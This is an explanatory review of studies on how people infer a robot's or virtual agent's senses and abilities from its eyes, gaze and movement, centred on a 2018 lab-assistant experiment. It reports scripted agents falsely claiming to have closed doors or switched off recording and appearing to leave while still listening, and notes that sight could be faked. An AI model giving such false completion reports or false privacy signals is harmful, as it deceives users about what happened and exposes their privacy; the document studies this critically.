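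Their experiment on telling people about the robot's senses gives indirect evidence. Another 65 people each watched the opaque, transparent and noisy versions. Before each video, 32 of them read a sentence about the robot's abilities, such as that it could see through things people cannot see through. The informed group predicted the robot's behaviour correctly in 24 of 38 glances (63%) and the uninformed group in 16 of 36 (44%), a difference that could be due to chance (p = .106). The information significantly improved predictions only with the opaque curtain, where it raised correct predictions by 42 percentage points.

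In this experiment the robot could not use sound, so the correct prediction in the noisy version was the old container. Suppose the uninformed group shared the earlier groups' assumptions and spread its glances evenly over the three videos. About 52% of those glances would have been correct if people assume that a robot cannot use sound, and about 18% if they assume that it can. The actual figure was 44%, much closer to the first, which suggests that the reported direction is right and the conclusion is wrong. The check is rough, because participants had already watched two other videos by then. Even if people do assume that a robot cannot use sound, that would not mean they think it is deaf, because a robot could hear the noises and still be unable to connect them with a container and a ball.

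The remaining experiment let participants from the two curtain conditions learn by watching the robot over five trials in all. In every trial the robot did the opposite of what people would expect, finding the ball despite the opaque curtain and getting it wrong despite the transparent one. Correct predictions rose from 26% of 23 glances on the first trial to 64% on the second, then stayed between 69% and 75%.

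Most of the improvement came after a single observation, but it is less clear what participants learned. They could have predicted the later trials from a simple rule, such as "it always points to the ball", without forming any view about the robot's eyes. That rule would not help them predict what the robot would do in a different task.

All four experiments used videos of one humanoid robot. Thellman and Ziemke expect the results to hold for other robots and for in-person encounters, but acknowledge that they don't know whether they will.

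People sometimes think a robot can do much more than see. Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* describes an online survey of 155 people. They watched a video in which someone distracted the robot Pepper and moved a ball from under one cup to another. To explain what Pepper did next, 19% of them said that it knew the person was deceiving it. Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation, so what people think a robot has noticed can affect how they deal with it.

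### Mistaken about the view, and confident

Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, asked people how sure they were, which neither of the previous two studies did. They also put a real Pepper robot in the room. People have a field of view of more than 180 degrees, while Pepper's camera covers about 54 degrees, or a strip about a metre wide at a distance of one metre.

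The 41 participants, aged 18 to 30, were building a model aeroplane and needed parts and tools from a 1.8-metre table in front of the robot, Pepper. If they thought Pepper could see an item, they asked the robot to hand it over. Otherwise they said they would fetch it themselves. Nobody told them whether they were right. They wore an augmented-reality headset and each made four judgements, one without a visual aid and three with different aids that showed how far the robot could see.

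| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper without any aid | 66% of 41 | 5.73 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% of 41 | 5.61 |
| Small blocks beside the eyes | 71% of 41 | 5.32 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% of 21 | 6.19 |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the view | 95% of 20 | 5.85 |

Without an aid, about one person in three was wrong, and the evidence that people did better than chance was inconclusive, yet they were fairly sure of their answers. The best aid raised accuracy by 29 points, so that people were nearly always right, but confidence did not differ reliably between any of the versions. Confidence therefore had poor resolution across versions, though we can't tell from these averages whether the people who were wrong felt less sure than the others.

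Wang and colleagues attribute the mistakes to people assuming that a robot has a human field of view. They had seen this in an earlier study of a robot tidying a table, in which someone asked the robot for a cup at the far end, outside its camera's view. Participants expected the robot to hand over the cup and wanted an explanation when it did not. The same assumption could plausibly explain the mistakes about Pepper, but the 2025 results combine cases where participants thought the robot could see an item that it couldn't with cases where they thought it couldn't see an item that it could. Only the first kind of mistake would come from assuming too wide a view.

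The researchers deepened Pepper's eye sockets until the rims would have limited an eyeball inside them to the camera's 54-degree field of view. Participants then seem to have used the eyes to work out what the robot could see, much as they would for a person looking through a narrow opening. With Pepper's normal, shallow eyes, the same reasoning leads people to the wrong answer.

*Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration*, a 2023 survey of robots that use cameras, describes a broader form of the mistake, in which people assume that a robot can see everything around it. It warns that they may then give the robot more responsibility than it can handle.

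### What a look is worth

People who don't know what sensors a robot has can still watch where its head and eyes point. Looking at an object suggests that the robot has detected it. This evidence is weaker the more often the robot would look there even without detecting the object.

In an experiment in Jensen's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Contingent Robot Response to the Situatedness of Human-Robot Interactions* (2018), participants taught a small humanoid robot to build English sentences. Depending on the group, the robot looked wherever the participant looked, kept its gaze still and nodded in response to what the participant said and did, or looked around at random. A robot that looks around at random will sometimes look at the right thing. Suppose there are five objects on a table, and a robot that has detected the one under discussion looks at it 80% of the time, while a robot looking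 at random does so 20% of the time. One correct look has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises an undecided observer's belief that the robot is detecting the objects, rather than looking at random, from 0.5 to 0.8. Three correct looks in a row, at three different objects, have a ratio of 64 and raise it to 0.98.

Multiplying the ratios is correct here because random looks are independent. But the virtual woman's walk, look and report at the laboratory door all came from one script, so a second or third cue added no evidence.

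A robot that turns towards a cup three times while a person is looking at it may not have detected the cup. It may be copying the person's gaze, which requires measuring only which way the person is looking. The observer has good evidence that the robot responds to people's gaze, but little evidence that it can find the cup when nobody is looking at it.

Seeing a robot look at an object doesn't necessarily persuade people that it understands what is going on, either. In another of Jensen's experiments, an industrial robot fetched the legs of an IKEA children's stool for participants to assemble. For some participants, the robot looked at each place before moving its arm there. For others, its head only followed the arm. Participants did not take the advance look as a sign that the robot understood their joint plan.

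An agent that looks at a user seems to be paying attention. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent*, a 2025 experiment, found that eye contact affected people's impressions of whether a face was trying to communicate, to a similar degree for human and robot faces. The robot faces had eyes much like human ones. Earlier studies had found differences between people and robots such as Nao, whose eyes don't move, so the result may not extend to simpler faces.

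A robot that seems to want to communicate may not be able to hear. It could hold someone's gaze with its microphone off, or record every word with its back turned. Eye contact can show that the robot has located a face, provided its eyes follow the person as they move.

In *Exploring Users' Perceptions on Position, Gaze Direction, and Gender of Virtual Agents*, Calvo, Wang and colleagues gave 48 adults in augmented-reality headsets hidden-object puzzles to solve on a screen. Four virtual assistants took turns helping them. Two were life-sized and sat or stood beside the participant, and two were small figures on the desk, one facing the participant and the other facing the screen. Each turned to look back whenever the participant looked at it.

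One participant liked the assistant facing the screen because it was "looking at the same things that I was". Another thought it seemed attentive but disliked being stared at the whole time. But neither where the assistants stood nor which way they faced affected ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and trustworthiness. The researchers didn't ask what people thought the assistants could see, so those beliefs could have changed without affecting the ratings.

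Some research measures people's reactions to a robot's gaze instead of their opinions. When a face on a screen looks to one side, people are quicker to notice things on that side, an effect known as gaze cueing. *Can the robot "see" what I see?* notes that human-like robots produce it consistently, and that arrows can too. Since nobody thinks an arrow can see, this shift of attention is poor evidence that people think a robot can see.

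How strongly a face's gaze shifts people's attention varies with what they believe about the face. *I See What You Mean*, a 2012 study, kept the pictures the same and changed only the description. A robot's face shifted attention more when participants believed a human was controlling it, and a human face shifted it less when they believed it was a mannequin. The effect was about twice as large when people had reason to think there was a mind behind the eyes. In these experiments, a prior belief strengthened the gaze's influence, whereas a user who infers from an agent's gaze that it can see is reasoning in the opposite direction.

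### Taking the robot's viewpoint

People sometimes work out how things look from a robot's position without being asked. Psychologists test this by asking participants to read a number on a table that looks like a 9 from their side and a 6 from the opposite side. When a person sits opposite, participants take longer to answer and more often say 6. Zhao and Malle (2022) found that people also take the viewpoint of humanoid robots such as Nao and Baxter, and do so more readily the more human the robot looks. They explain this as a habit that people form with other humans and carry over to things that resemble humans.

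The finding could help explain why participants misjudged Pepper's field of view. Someone who imagines the scene from the robot's position is likely to imagine a human field of view, since that is the only one they have experienced. None of the studies tests this link.

*People Do not Automatically Take the Level-1 Visual Perspective of Humanoid Robot Avatars* (2021) found that people don't automatically judge whether such a robot can see an object. Level 1 means judging whether someone can see an object, and level 2 means judging how it looks to them. In *Try to see it my way*, presented at a 2025 conference, Berio described one study that found no evidence for level 1 with humanoid robots and another that found evidence for level 2. It is odd that people would work out how a number looks to a robot without registering whether the robot can see it. *More Than Meets The Eye* (2024) suggests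 that appearance may matter in this research partly because the studies use pictures on a screen, where the robot and the participant don't interact or share a space.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Good to see you R2-D2*, propose that what an agent does matters more than whether it looks human. Their participants pressed a left key for a light blue square and a right key for a dark blue one. A simple figure appeared beside the squares, turned sideways so that its left and right were the top and bottom of the screen. Anyone who took the figure's viewpoint would be slightly quicker to press the left key when the square was on the figure's left. After each correct answer, the figure looked at the square, reached for it, or did both.

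In the first experiment, with 36 people and a figure made of a circle, an eye and two tentacles, responses were faster, by about 5 milliseconds, only when the figure both looked and reached. The second experiment, with 36 other people, used a machine with a camera for a head. Responses were 10 milliseconds faster when it looked and reached and 5 milliseconds faster when it only looked, while reaching alone had no reliable effect. In a third experiment, with 48 people, responses were 10 milliseconds faster when a look came before a reach, but no faster when the reach came first.

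Hu and colleagues conclude that people take an agent's viewpoint when its behaviour appears to follow from what it has perceived. This fits how people judge one another, since someone who picks up a cup and only then looks at it probably did not use their eyes to find it. The finding also suggests that a designer could fake sight most convincingly by making an agent look before it acts. The figures in the study had no sight, and it is easy to program a camera-shaped head to turn half a second before an arm moves.

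The effects are only 1 or 2 percent of a response time of about half a second, so they are weak evidence that people form a considered belief about what the agent sees. Wahn and Wiese (2025) report in *Humans take the visuospatial perspective of robots and objects* that people even take the viewpoint of objects that imply someone's presence. People seem able to imagine the view from a place without deciding whether anything there can see.

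### Reactions to real events

A reaction to something that has just happened is usually better evidence that an agent can sense its surroundings than a look is. An agent that cannot sense a door slamming or a person waving will rarely respond at the right moment, because the timing is hard to predict. Suppose a character that senses a wave turns towards it within two seconds 70% of the time, and one that can't happens to turn that way in about 10% of two-second periods. A prompt turn then has a likelihood ratio of 7, and another prompt turn after a second unexpected wave raises the ratio to 49.

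Kangsoo Kim, who led the door experiment, wrote a doctoral dissertation on how virtual people respond to real surroundings. *Environmental Physical–Virtual Interaction to Improve Social Presence with a Virtual Human* (2018) describes three experiments in which participants wore an augmented-reality headset and talked with a virtual woman. A hidden operator triggered her words and gestures.

In one experiment, 20 people met two virtual women in electric wheelchairs, one after the other. One entered through an open door and steered around the tables, while the other passed through a closed door and then through the tables. Participants rated how well each could see, hear, touch, smell and taste. The woman who avoided the furniture averaged 3.30 out of 7 across the five senses, and the other averaged 2.73. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = .063), but it may be larger for sight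 alone. Both scores were below the middle of the scale, and participants were right to be sceptical because neither character could sense anything.

Avoiding furniture doesn't prove that a character can see, because it may be following a stored plan of the room. Such a character would walk through a chair that someone moved into its path after the plan was stored. Walking through a table doesn't prove that a character can't see, either, since the software may have detected the table but not used the information.

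In another experiment, the character asked participants to move a real chair out of her way. An experimenter opened the door for her, and the real furniture hid parts of her body as it would hide a real person's. A comparison group saw her pass through the door and the chair without asking for anything. Each group had 11 people. The first rated her intelligence at 4.15 out of 5, and the second at 3.59. Because the groups differed in more than the request, the ratings can't show how much it contributed. But one participant clearly inferred awareness from her reaction, commenting, "I didn't know that she could tell the chair was there". A participant who had moved the chair also offered to open the door for her.

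In the third experiment, a real fan turned from side to side beside a table, fluttering real papers, while 18 people each talked with the character under three conditions. In one, the virtual paper in front of her stayed still. In another it fluttered whenever the fan blew on it, and in the third she also glanced at the fan or put a hand on the paper to hold it down. Participants most often chose the third version as the one where she interacted most with her surroundings, though more of them preferred the second. Kim thought the character's glances at the fan might have made her seem distracted from the conversation.

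Ratings of how much she seemed to be in the same room were significantly higher in the third version than in the first, but the fluttering alone made no reliable difference. One of the rating questions asked whether she seemed to be watching the participant and aware of them, but none asked whether she could sense the wind, so the ratings do not show whether participants believed she could.

Jensen's thesis includes a stronger test, because participants themselves produced the event the robot could respond to. In the stool-building task, the robot made a small mistake and participants gestured to correct it. With one group, the robot changed what it was doing, and with the other it continued with the first instruction. A single successful correction changed how people regarded the robot and how they instructed it afterwards. A script could not have responded correctly to a gesture that the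 participant chose in the moment, although a hidden operator could.

Such evidence is good for judging the ability it concerns but much weaker for judging others. Jensen warns that the more awareness a robot displays, the more people expect it to perceive, understand and do, which can lead them to overestimate it. In another of the thesis's experiments, a robot that remembered whether the participant liked Lego and remarked on the weather seemed more aware in general than one that did neither, though these behaviours don't require sight. It would likewise be a mistake to conclude from a robot's response to a wave that it will notice a child on the stairs.

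### Eyes in one place, sensors in another

People can tell a good deal about what a person perceives from where their eyes are pointed. *A visual perceptual perspective on gaze in social robotics* (2026) considers what a robot would notice in a group if it saw as people do. It would notice a person it was looking at directly and would probably notice someone turning their head at the edge of its view, but it could miss a third person who moved only their eyes. An agent with painted or animated eyes either lacks these limits or has quite different ones, because its software receives no input through those eyes.

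The fan experiment shows unusually clearly the difference between what a character appears to sense and what the system detects. A wind sensor hidden under the table made the virtual paper flutter, so the paper's movement was evidence that the system could detect moving air. The character's glance at the fan was not, because the operator triggered it. A participant who judged by the character's body would have concluded that the character had seen the fan. The system had only measured a draught, with no information about its cause, so it would have reacted the same way to an open window.

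Calvo and colleagues' assistants worked in a similar way. They looked back at participants because the headset measured which way the participant's head was pointing. They could give hints about the right puzzle because the game's software passed on which one was showing, and a researcher chose their replies. The small figure facing the screen saw no more of it than the one facing away, so turning the second figure around would not have given it a better view.

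Users who judge an agent's senses by its eyes will be too confident about what it perceives where the eyes are facing and too doubtful about what it perceives elsewhere. They may hold up a medicine bottle to a character that has no access to a camera. They may also think that a robot with a camera in its back can't see behind it, or repeat an instruction because the robot was looking elsewhere the first time.

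The second error matters most when people would rather the agent did not see or hear them. When one of Calvo's assistants turned back to the screen, the headset kept measuring the participant's head so that the assistant could look up again at the right time. A voice assistant that wakes when someone says its name must also keep its microphone on while its character looks away, closes its eyes or leaves the room. Users can't learn anything about the sensors from these gestures unless the designer has linked the two, for example by cutting the microphone's power when the eyes close. Participants in the 2018 door experiment faced a version of this problem when they asked the virtual assistant for privacy.

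Telling users once where the sensors are may not be enough, because the agent's face keeps suggesting something else. The hidden-ball experiments give some reason to doubt that it is, since a sentence read just before the video helped reliably with only one of the three versions. But they tested what people expected a robot to perceive, not whether people felt watched or overheard. Someone can know that a character's eyes are a drawing and still lower their voice only when it turns to look at them.

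## Judging what an agent can do from its gestures and movement

An agent that walks up to a lamp and reaches for the switch appears to have understood the user's request and to be able to carry it out. If the agent is a virtual character, walking to the lamp rather than the heater can be good evidence that it understood. The movement is much weaker evidence of ability, because an animated hand can't press a real switch. The agent has to change things in the room by other means, such as a network signal to the bulb, which the user can't see.

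Kim and colleagues' 2018 laboratory-door experiment is still the most direct test of how much people infer from such movement. Participants met the walking agent and two other versions with exactly the same abilities, so an accurate judge would have been equally confident in all three.

### One assistant in three versions

The 15 participants, 10 men and 5 women aged 23 to 66, were students, staff, artists and technicians from around a university. They rated their experience with voice assistants such as Alexa at 3.3 out of 7 on average. Each sat in a room about four metres square, with an open doorway to the rest of the laboratory, and interacted with three "lab assistants" in separate sessions. The researchers varied the order of the versions and shuffled the agents' names so that a likeable name couldn't favour one version.

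One version was only a voice from a loudspeaker near the back wall. Another was a virtual woman who stood in one place and used a virtual tablet computer. In the third, the woman walked around the room and could leave it.

Each session began with the participant asking the agent to turn on a real floor lamp. With the voice version, the light came on after a short wait. The stationary woman looked at the lamp, took out her tablet, tapped it until the light came on and put it away. The walking woman went over to the lamp, reached for the switch and appeared to flip it. In every version, the researchers' software switched on the bulb over the network. The researchers matched the timing so that no version seemed quicker than another.

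Kim and colleagues used the lamp to show participants that the agent could make things happen. The seven requests that followed had no working function behind them:

| What the participant asked for | What the agent reported | The ability the participant then rated |
|---|---|---|
| A check on whether anyone else was in the lab | "There were a few people around." | Seeing the lab |
| A check on whether it was quiet enough | "The current noise level may be too high for a sensitive experiment." | Hearing sounds in the lab |
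| A check on the temperature | "I feel that the current temperature matches the experiment settings." | Feeling the temperature |
| Closing the main door | "I closed the main door." | Closing the door |
| Telling someone that the experiment would end in 10 minutes | "I told someone outside." | Informing someone |
| Telling someone that the participant felt unwell | "I informed someone about the problem." | Informing someone |
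| Turning off the video and audio recording | "I turned off the recording system." | Turning off the recording |

For an errand such as closing the door, the walking woman went out through the doorway and came back. The stationary woman tapped her tablet, and the voice version waited the same length of time before reporting. After each report, the participant rated on paper, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that the agent "was able to" do the thing in question.

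Participants sat in an open-topped room with an open doorway, so they could partly check two of the reports by hearing roughly how noisy the lab was and feeling how warm it was. They could not check the door, the messages or the recording system without getting up.

### What walking added

| Average confidence (1 to 7) | Walking woman | Stationary woman | Voice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness (seeing, hearing, temperature) | 5.44 | 4.60 | 4.27 |
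| Influence (door, messages, recording) | 4.58 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Privacy (the agent can no longer see or hear) | 5.07 | 3.27 | 2.67 |

Only the walking woman differed reliably from the other two versions. The stationary woman scored slightly higher than the voice on every measure, but each difference could easily be chance (p = .255 for awareness, .456 for influence and .228 for privacy). A body alone did not reliably make people more confident in what the agent could do.

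The body did change how people felt about the agent. After each session, participants rated how strongly they felt that the agent was in the room and communicating with them. The ratings averaged 3.62 for the voice, 4.50 for the stationary woman and 5.38 for the walking woman, and all three differences were reliable. So people can feel more strongly that a character is there with them without being more confident that it can close a door. A separate questionnaire on trust in the technology, which covered reliability and functionality among other things, showed the same pattern as the confidence ratings. The walking woman scored highest, and the voice and the stationary woman did not reliably differ.

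In all three versions, people were more willing to believe that the agent could sense the laboratory than that it could change it, by 0.80 to 0.87 points. Sensing may seem easier than changing things. The room also had tracking and camera equipment overhead, so participants had some reason to think the system could sense things, but no comparable reason to think it could shut a door.

Walking raised people's confidence in the agent over the stationary version by almost the same amount on both scales, 0.84 points for awareness and 0.85 for influence. This suggests that people took walking as a sign of general competence rather than of particular abilities. If they had taken it only as a sign that the agent could move around, it should have raised confidence most for the door, which a person has to walk to, and least for the recording system, which a networked agent could turn off from anywhere.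 Kim and colleagues averaged the four influence questions, so the ratings can't show whether people made that distinction.

### The trouble with the tablet

Many participants complained to the researchers afterwards about the stationary woman's tablet. They couldn't be sure whether she was carrying out the request or doing something else on it, and some felt she was being impolite or ignoring them. The complaint is reasonable, because tapping a screen looks much the same whether someone is locking a door or reading the news.

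Participants had more confidence in the woman who walked over and pressed the switch, although the tablet animation more accurately showed how software turns on a networked lamp. Software sends the lamp a command, which is roughly what someone does with a smart-home tablet.

People may have preferred the walking agent because walking shows what it has understood. When it heads for the lamp, it has evidently worked out which object the user meant, and when it heads for the wrong door, the user can see the mistake and correct it. The tablet gave no such information until the light came on. The preference would be partly sensible if people treated the walk as a sign of understanding and judged separately whether the door was shut, but the ratings suggest that they didn't separate the two.

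### An agent that leaves the room but keeps listening

At the end of each session, the participant asked for some time alone. The agent replied, "Sure, no problem. Just shout my name when you need me." The walking woman then left through the doorway. The stationary woman put on headphones and closed her eyes, and the voice did nothing further. Participants rated how confident they were that the agent could no longer hear or see them.

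The walking woman averaged 5.07 and the voice 2.67, the widest gap Kim and colleagues found on any confidence measure. The stationary woman, who wore headphones and closed her eyes to send the same message, averaged 3.27.

All three versions could see and hear the participant equally well, because the hidden operator followed everything over live video and audio and had to keep listening for the participant's call. A person could keep the promise to give privacy and still come when called, because someone two rooms away hears a shout but not a murmur. The assistant's microphone stays in place when the character walks out of the door, so it picks up as much as before.

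People were therefore most accurate about the voice and least accurate about the walking woman. They underestimated the agent's abilities. Underestimating an agent usually means only a missed opportunity, but here it could lead someone to make a private phone call near an open microphone. The false report about the recording system carried the same risk, since a participant who believed it would have thought the cameras were off.

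The participants' doubts about the headphones are harder to interpret. Some may have reasoned correctly that a drawing of headphones doesn't block sound, while others may have felt observed because someone was still standing there. Kim and colleagues compare the stationary woman to home assistants that stay in plain view and change their lights to show that their sensors are off. If people react to the device's presence and not to the signal, they will be too wary of a speaker that truthfully shows its sensors are off, and too reassured when a character leaves, since its sensors may still be on.

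Participants also rated how comfortable they would be telling the agent about their health, finances and personal details. The differences were small (4.40 for the walking woman, 4.18 for the stationary one and 3.84 for the voice), and only the difference between the walking woman and the voice was reliable. People were therefore not much more comfortable confiding in an agent they thought would leave them alone. Kim and colleagues collected only ratings, so it is unknown whether people behaved more freely once the woman had gone.

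### Body, movement or something else

Kim and colleagues think that the combination of a visible body and the ability to move around produced the higher confidence. Their design can't confirm this, because the versions differed in several ways at once:

| | Voice only | Stationary woman | Walking woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a visible body | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a tablet | No | Yes | No |
| Walks around the room | No | No | Yes |
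| Appears to touch real objects | No | No | Yes |
| Can walk out of sight | No | No | Yes |

The stationary and walking women differ in four rows of the table, and any of these differences could explain the walking woman's higher ratings. The tablet makes the comparison hardest to interpret. Having a body may have raised confidence in the stationary woman while the irritating tablet lowered it, leaving her about level with the voice. In that case, a woman who stood still and only looked at the lamp might have done better than the voice.

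Every version that moved had a human body, so the experiment also can't show whether the body was necessary. A ball of light that drifted out through the doorway, or a voice that moved away down the corridor, might have worked as well as a walking woman. Separating the effects of body and movement would take at least four versions, covering every combination of with and without each, and none should use a tablet.

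The evidence that walking makes people think an agent can sense things, or has stopped sensing them, is stronger than the evidence that it makes them think the agent can change things. The researchers analysed 12 measures without correcting for multiple comparisons. The overall differences in awareness (p = .001) and privacy (p < .001) would remain significant after this correction, but the overall difference in influence (p = .039) would not. The study also had only 15 participants, because the researchers expected large effects, and small experiments that do find an effect tend to overstate its size.

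Participants met all three versions in turn and answered the same questions each time, so they could easily see what the researchers were comparing. Some may have rated the most elaborate agent highest because it seemed to deserve it. Varying the order guards against practice and fatigue effects, but not against this bias. The balance was also imperfect, because 15 people can't be divided evenly among the six possible orders.

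Participants were also wearing an unfamiliar headset and talking to what they had heard was a laboratory prototype. Heyselaar's explanation for why people stopped being polite to desktop computers is that the effect belongs to new technology and wears off, and the same could be true of walking characters. Kim and colleagues also expect the difference to shrink, but because people who grow up with virtual assistants will trust them to influence the physical world whether or not they walk. A single session can't settle the matter, and the researchers say that trust probably forms over days or weeks, as an agent does or doesn't do what people ask.

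Later work has sometimes overstated the 2018 result. In *Reducing Task Load with an Embodied Intelligent Virtual Assistant for Improved Performance*, Kim, de Melo and colleagues report that embodiment and locomotion both improved people's view of what the agent could sense and influence, but the 2018 data support this only for the two combined.

Their own 2020 experiment points to a different benefit of having a body. Thirty-four people ranked 15 items by how useful each would be for surviving in a desert, once alone, once with a voice assistant and once with a small virtual woman who walked about on the table. Both assistants improved the rankings, but people found the task less demanding with the woman than with the voice. She gave advice and never claimed to have done anything in the room, so the experiment didn't test whether people overestimate a character's physical abilities. It does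 show that a body can be worth adding even if it makes users no more confident.

### Friendlier movement

If walking raises confidence, a more appealing walk might raise it further. Randhavane, Bera and colleagues (*FVA*, 2019) tested this with 20 people and the same seven tasks. First, 68 people recruited online rated 49 recorded walks for friendliness. The researchers then gave a virtual man one of the friendliest walks and had him make eye contact, nod as he reported each task complete, and wave goodbye. A plain version had an average walk and did none of these things. Each participant met both versions with two different appearances, one modelled on a celebrity.

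| Average rating (1 to 7) | Plain version | Friendly version | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 4.71 | 5.05 | .046 |
| Confidence in awareness | 5.08 | 5.31 | .862 |
| Confidence in influence | 4.94 | 5.06 | .732 |

People found the friendly version somewhat friendlier, but there is no good evidence that they thought it more capable. The paper still says that the friendly movements increased users' confidence in the agent's abilities, though it acknowledges that the differences were not significant. The test it used depends on which version each person rated higher. For awareness, the published result fits 17 comparisons favoring the friendly version and 16 favoring the plain one. For influence, it fits 18 against 16. Both splits are close to chance, so the friendly version's higher averages must come from a few people who rated it much higher than the plain one.

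Randhavane and colleagues suggest that people judge friendliness and competence separately, so seeming friendlier doesn't necessarily make someone seem more competent. This agrees with the 2018 finding that a body made the agent seem more present but didn't reliably make people more confident in it.

Both versions of the agent in the 2019 experiment walked into the next room for every task, so the experiment did not test locomotion again. In that room, the agent stood with his back to the participant for five seconds, whether he was supposed to be closing a door or telling someone that the participant was ill. He then came back and reported in writing that he had succeeded. He had done none of the tasks, yet participants' confidence averaged around 5 out of 7. People may only need to see an agent leave and return, without a convincing imitation of the action, but this is a guess because the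 experiment had no agent that stayed put for comparison.

### When users can see the outcome

Kim and colleagues believe that participants would have been equally confident in all three versions if they had been able to see the results. Someone who asks for a light and sees it come on doesn't need to judge from the assistant's manner whether the request worked. On this view, a voice is enough for most requests to home assistants, and a body helps only with tasks in another room.

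An experiment from the same group in the same year, *Seeing is Believing* by Haesler, Kim and colleagues, gives this some support. Thirty-four men with an average age of 21.6 sat in a mock living room and asked Amazon's Alexa to turn on the lamp, turn on a heater in the bathroom, close the garage door and lock a door in the living room. All of them heard Alexa confirm each task, and half also saw Alexa as a virtual woman who walked to each place, or out of the room, and acted the task out. The lamp really lit up, but the lock was a fake that gave no light or sound.

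Both groups were very sure about the lamp. For the heater, the garage door and the lock, trust was slightly higher with the virtual woman, but the difference was not significant. Across all four tasks, trust averaged 5.99 out of 7 with her and 5.65 without her. The study had 17 people in each group. With ratings this scattered, it would have needed about 240 per group for an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2018 result.

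The voice alone may have scored high because people already knew Alexa. In the 2018 experiment, the anonymous voice averaged only 3.47 for influence. The questions and participants differed between the studies, but Haesler and colleagues also noticed that people arrived with a settled opinion of Alexa as a commercial product that works. A familiar brand may raise people's confidence in a voice, as walking did for an unknown prototype. The brand is a better cue than an animated walk if the product usually does what it reports, but that record doesn't mean it can operate a lock that isn't connected to anything.

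Wang, Smith and Ruiz (2019), in *Exploring Virtual Agents for Augmented Reality*, similarly found that an assistant's appearance made no significant difference to how helpful or trustworthy people found it, in a task where they could judge the help for themselves. Twenty-four students looked for objects hidden in pictures and asked four assistants for hints: a voice, one that looked like a smart speaker, a full-size man sitting across the desk and a miniature man on the desk. All four gave real hints from the same software. Appearance did affect how present, relatable and realistic the assistants seemed. One participant said the bare voice "allowed me to imagine that it had a face and thoughts", whereas the speaker did not. Because some users imagine a body for a voice, a voice-only assistant is not a neutral baseline.

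In *An Embodied AR Navigation Agent* (Yang, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025), 20 people told a phone where in a building they wanted to go, such as the largest meeting room. They then followed either arrows drawn over the camera's view of the corridor, or the same arrows and a virtual person who walked ahead of them. In both versions, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o interpreted the requests and usually found the right destination. After four walks, participants compared the two versions on a scale where 1 favoured the arrows alone, 3 was neutral and 5 favoured the virtual guide.

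The median answer was 5 for which version seemed more intelligent and which was more enjoyable, and 4 for which guidance felt "more trustworthy or confident". Yang and colleagues write in their discussion that trust did not differ substantially, but the shift towards the guide was significant in their test (p = .038). The guide made the system seem much more intelligent, although its intelligence was the same, and slightly increased people's trust.

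This result broadly fits what Kim and colleagues expected. Participants could see whether they had arrived at the right room, so a body could add less to their trust. Intelligence is harder to check, and the guide made the most difference there. But participants chose between two versions, so their answers show a preference and not how much they trusted either one. The guide also combined a body, walking and gestures, as the walking woman had in 2018, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these mattered.

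One of the guide's movements did carry information. When the user fell too far behind, the guide slowed down, stopped and half turned towards them, and it set off again only when they had caught up. It measured the distance between them using the phone's estimated position. A recorded animation couldn't have done this reliably, so the waiting is good evidence that the system was tracking the user. It isn't evidence that the route was right, because the phone's position estimate sometimes drifted and the guide could walk just as naturally in the wrong direction.

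### Characters that really move things

A virtual character can't push a real object, but a machine can move the object when the character appears to push it. Kim and colleagues, who ran the 2018 experiment, cite an earlier study of theirs in which a wobbly table that a virtual character seemed to move strengthened people's sense of sharing the room with the character. In *Mixed Reality Tabletop Gameplay* (Lee, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), people played a board game against a virtual human, with each player moving a token along a shared table. The study compared an opponent that could move only a virtual token with one that could also affect physical objects.

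A real token sliding across the table gives direct feedback that anyone can see, even without a headset. But, like the lamp in the 2018 experiment, it demonstrates only one ability.

Kari and Abtahi (2025), in *Reality Promises*, extended the trick to a whole room. In their system, a mobile robot carries real objects while the user's headset hides the robot from view. Objects can seem to appear from nowhere, or a character can seem to push them. According to Princeton University's *Erasing the seams between the virtual and physical worlds*, the system hides the robot by showing the user a detailed digital copy of the room, made beforehand, where the robot would be. It can add things to the view in the same way, such as an animated bee. *May the Mixed Reality Be with You*, a news article about the system, describes a demonstration in which a virtual companion delivers objects or takes them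 away.

Here the user is right that the companion's apparent delivery has produced a real cup, but wrong about how the cup got there. That error matters as soon as the user asks for something else. A bee that has fetched a cup from the table looks as if it could fetch one from the top of a cupboard, but the hidden robot may be unable to reach that high. A companion that floats over a doorstep looks as if it could go anywhere in the house, but the robot may be unable to climb stairs, and the system needs a scan of every room. Both mistakes would show poor specificity.

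Hiding the robot could also make people overlook a physical risk. Users judge where it is safe to stand partly by what they can see moving, so a user who sees only a bee has no reason to step aside for a machine carrying a cup. A designer would have to make the robot avoid people reliably without depending on them to move.

### Headsets and smart glasses since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 comparison with a current headset or smart glasses. Such a study would be more realistic now, because agents can actually do several of the things that the lab assistant only pretended to do. *ControlAnything* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent writes the software to connect a device after the user selects it. The paper also lists several related systems. In one, agents built on language models hold conversations in augmented reality and control household devices. Another, AutoBridge,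 writes and tests its own connections to new smart-home devices and, as a final check, asks a person yes-or-no questions about whether the real device responded.

An AI agent in smart glasses usually has no body. In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to an agent that can see what the wearer sees and act on spoken requests. It can add a book to an online shopping basket, write a note from a printed receipt or change the colour of a smart bulb. The program that carries out the task sends its result to the language model, which tells the wearer what happened. This confirmation can still be wrong, but unlike the lab assistant's "Done", it is based on the result of an action.

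The study tested 12 people with three systems. One could see through the glasses but couldn't act, another could act from a phone but couldn't see, and the full system could do both. This design separates awareness from influence more cleanly than studies of virtual characters do, and it uses real abilities. Depending on the task, people were 13 to 37% faster with the full system. They also rated each system's reliability and their trust and confidence in it.

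Liu and colleagues varied the abilities of an agent that had no body, while Kim and colleagues changed only the agent's body. An experiment that varied both could measure whether a walking character makes users better or worse at telling a capable agent from an incapable one.

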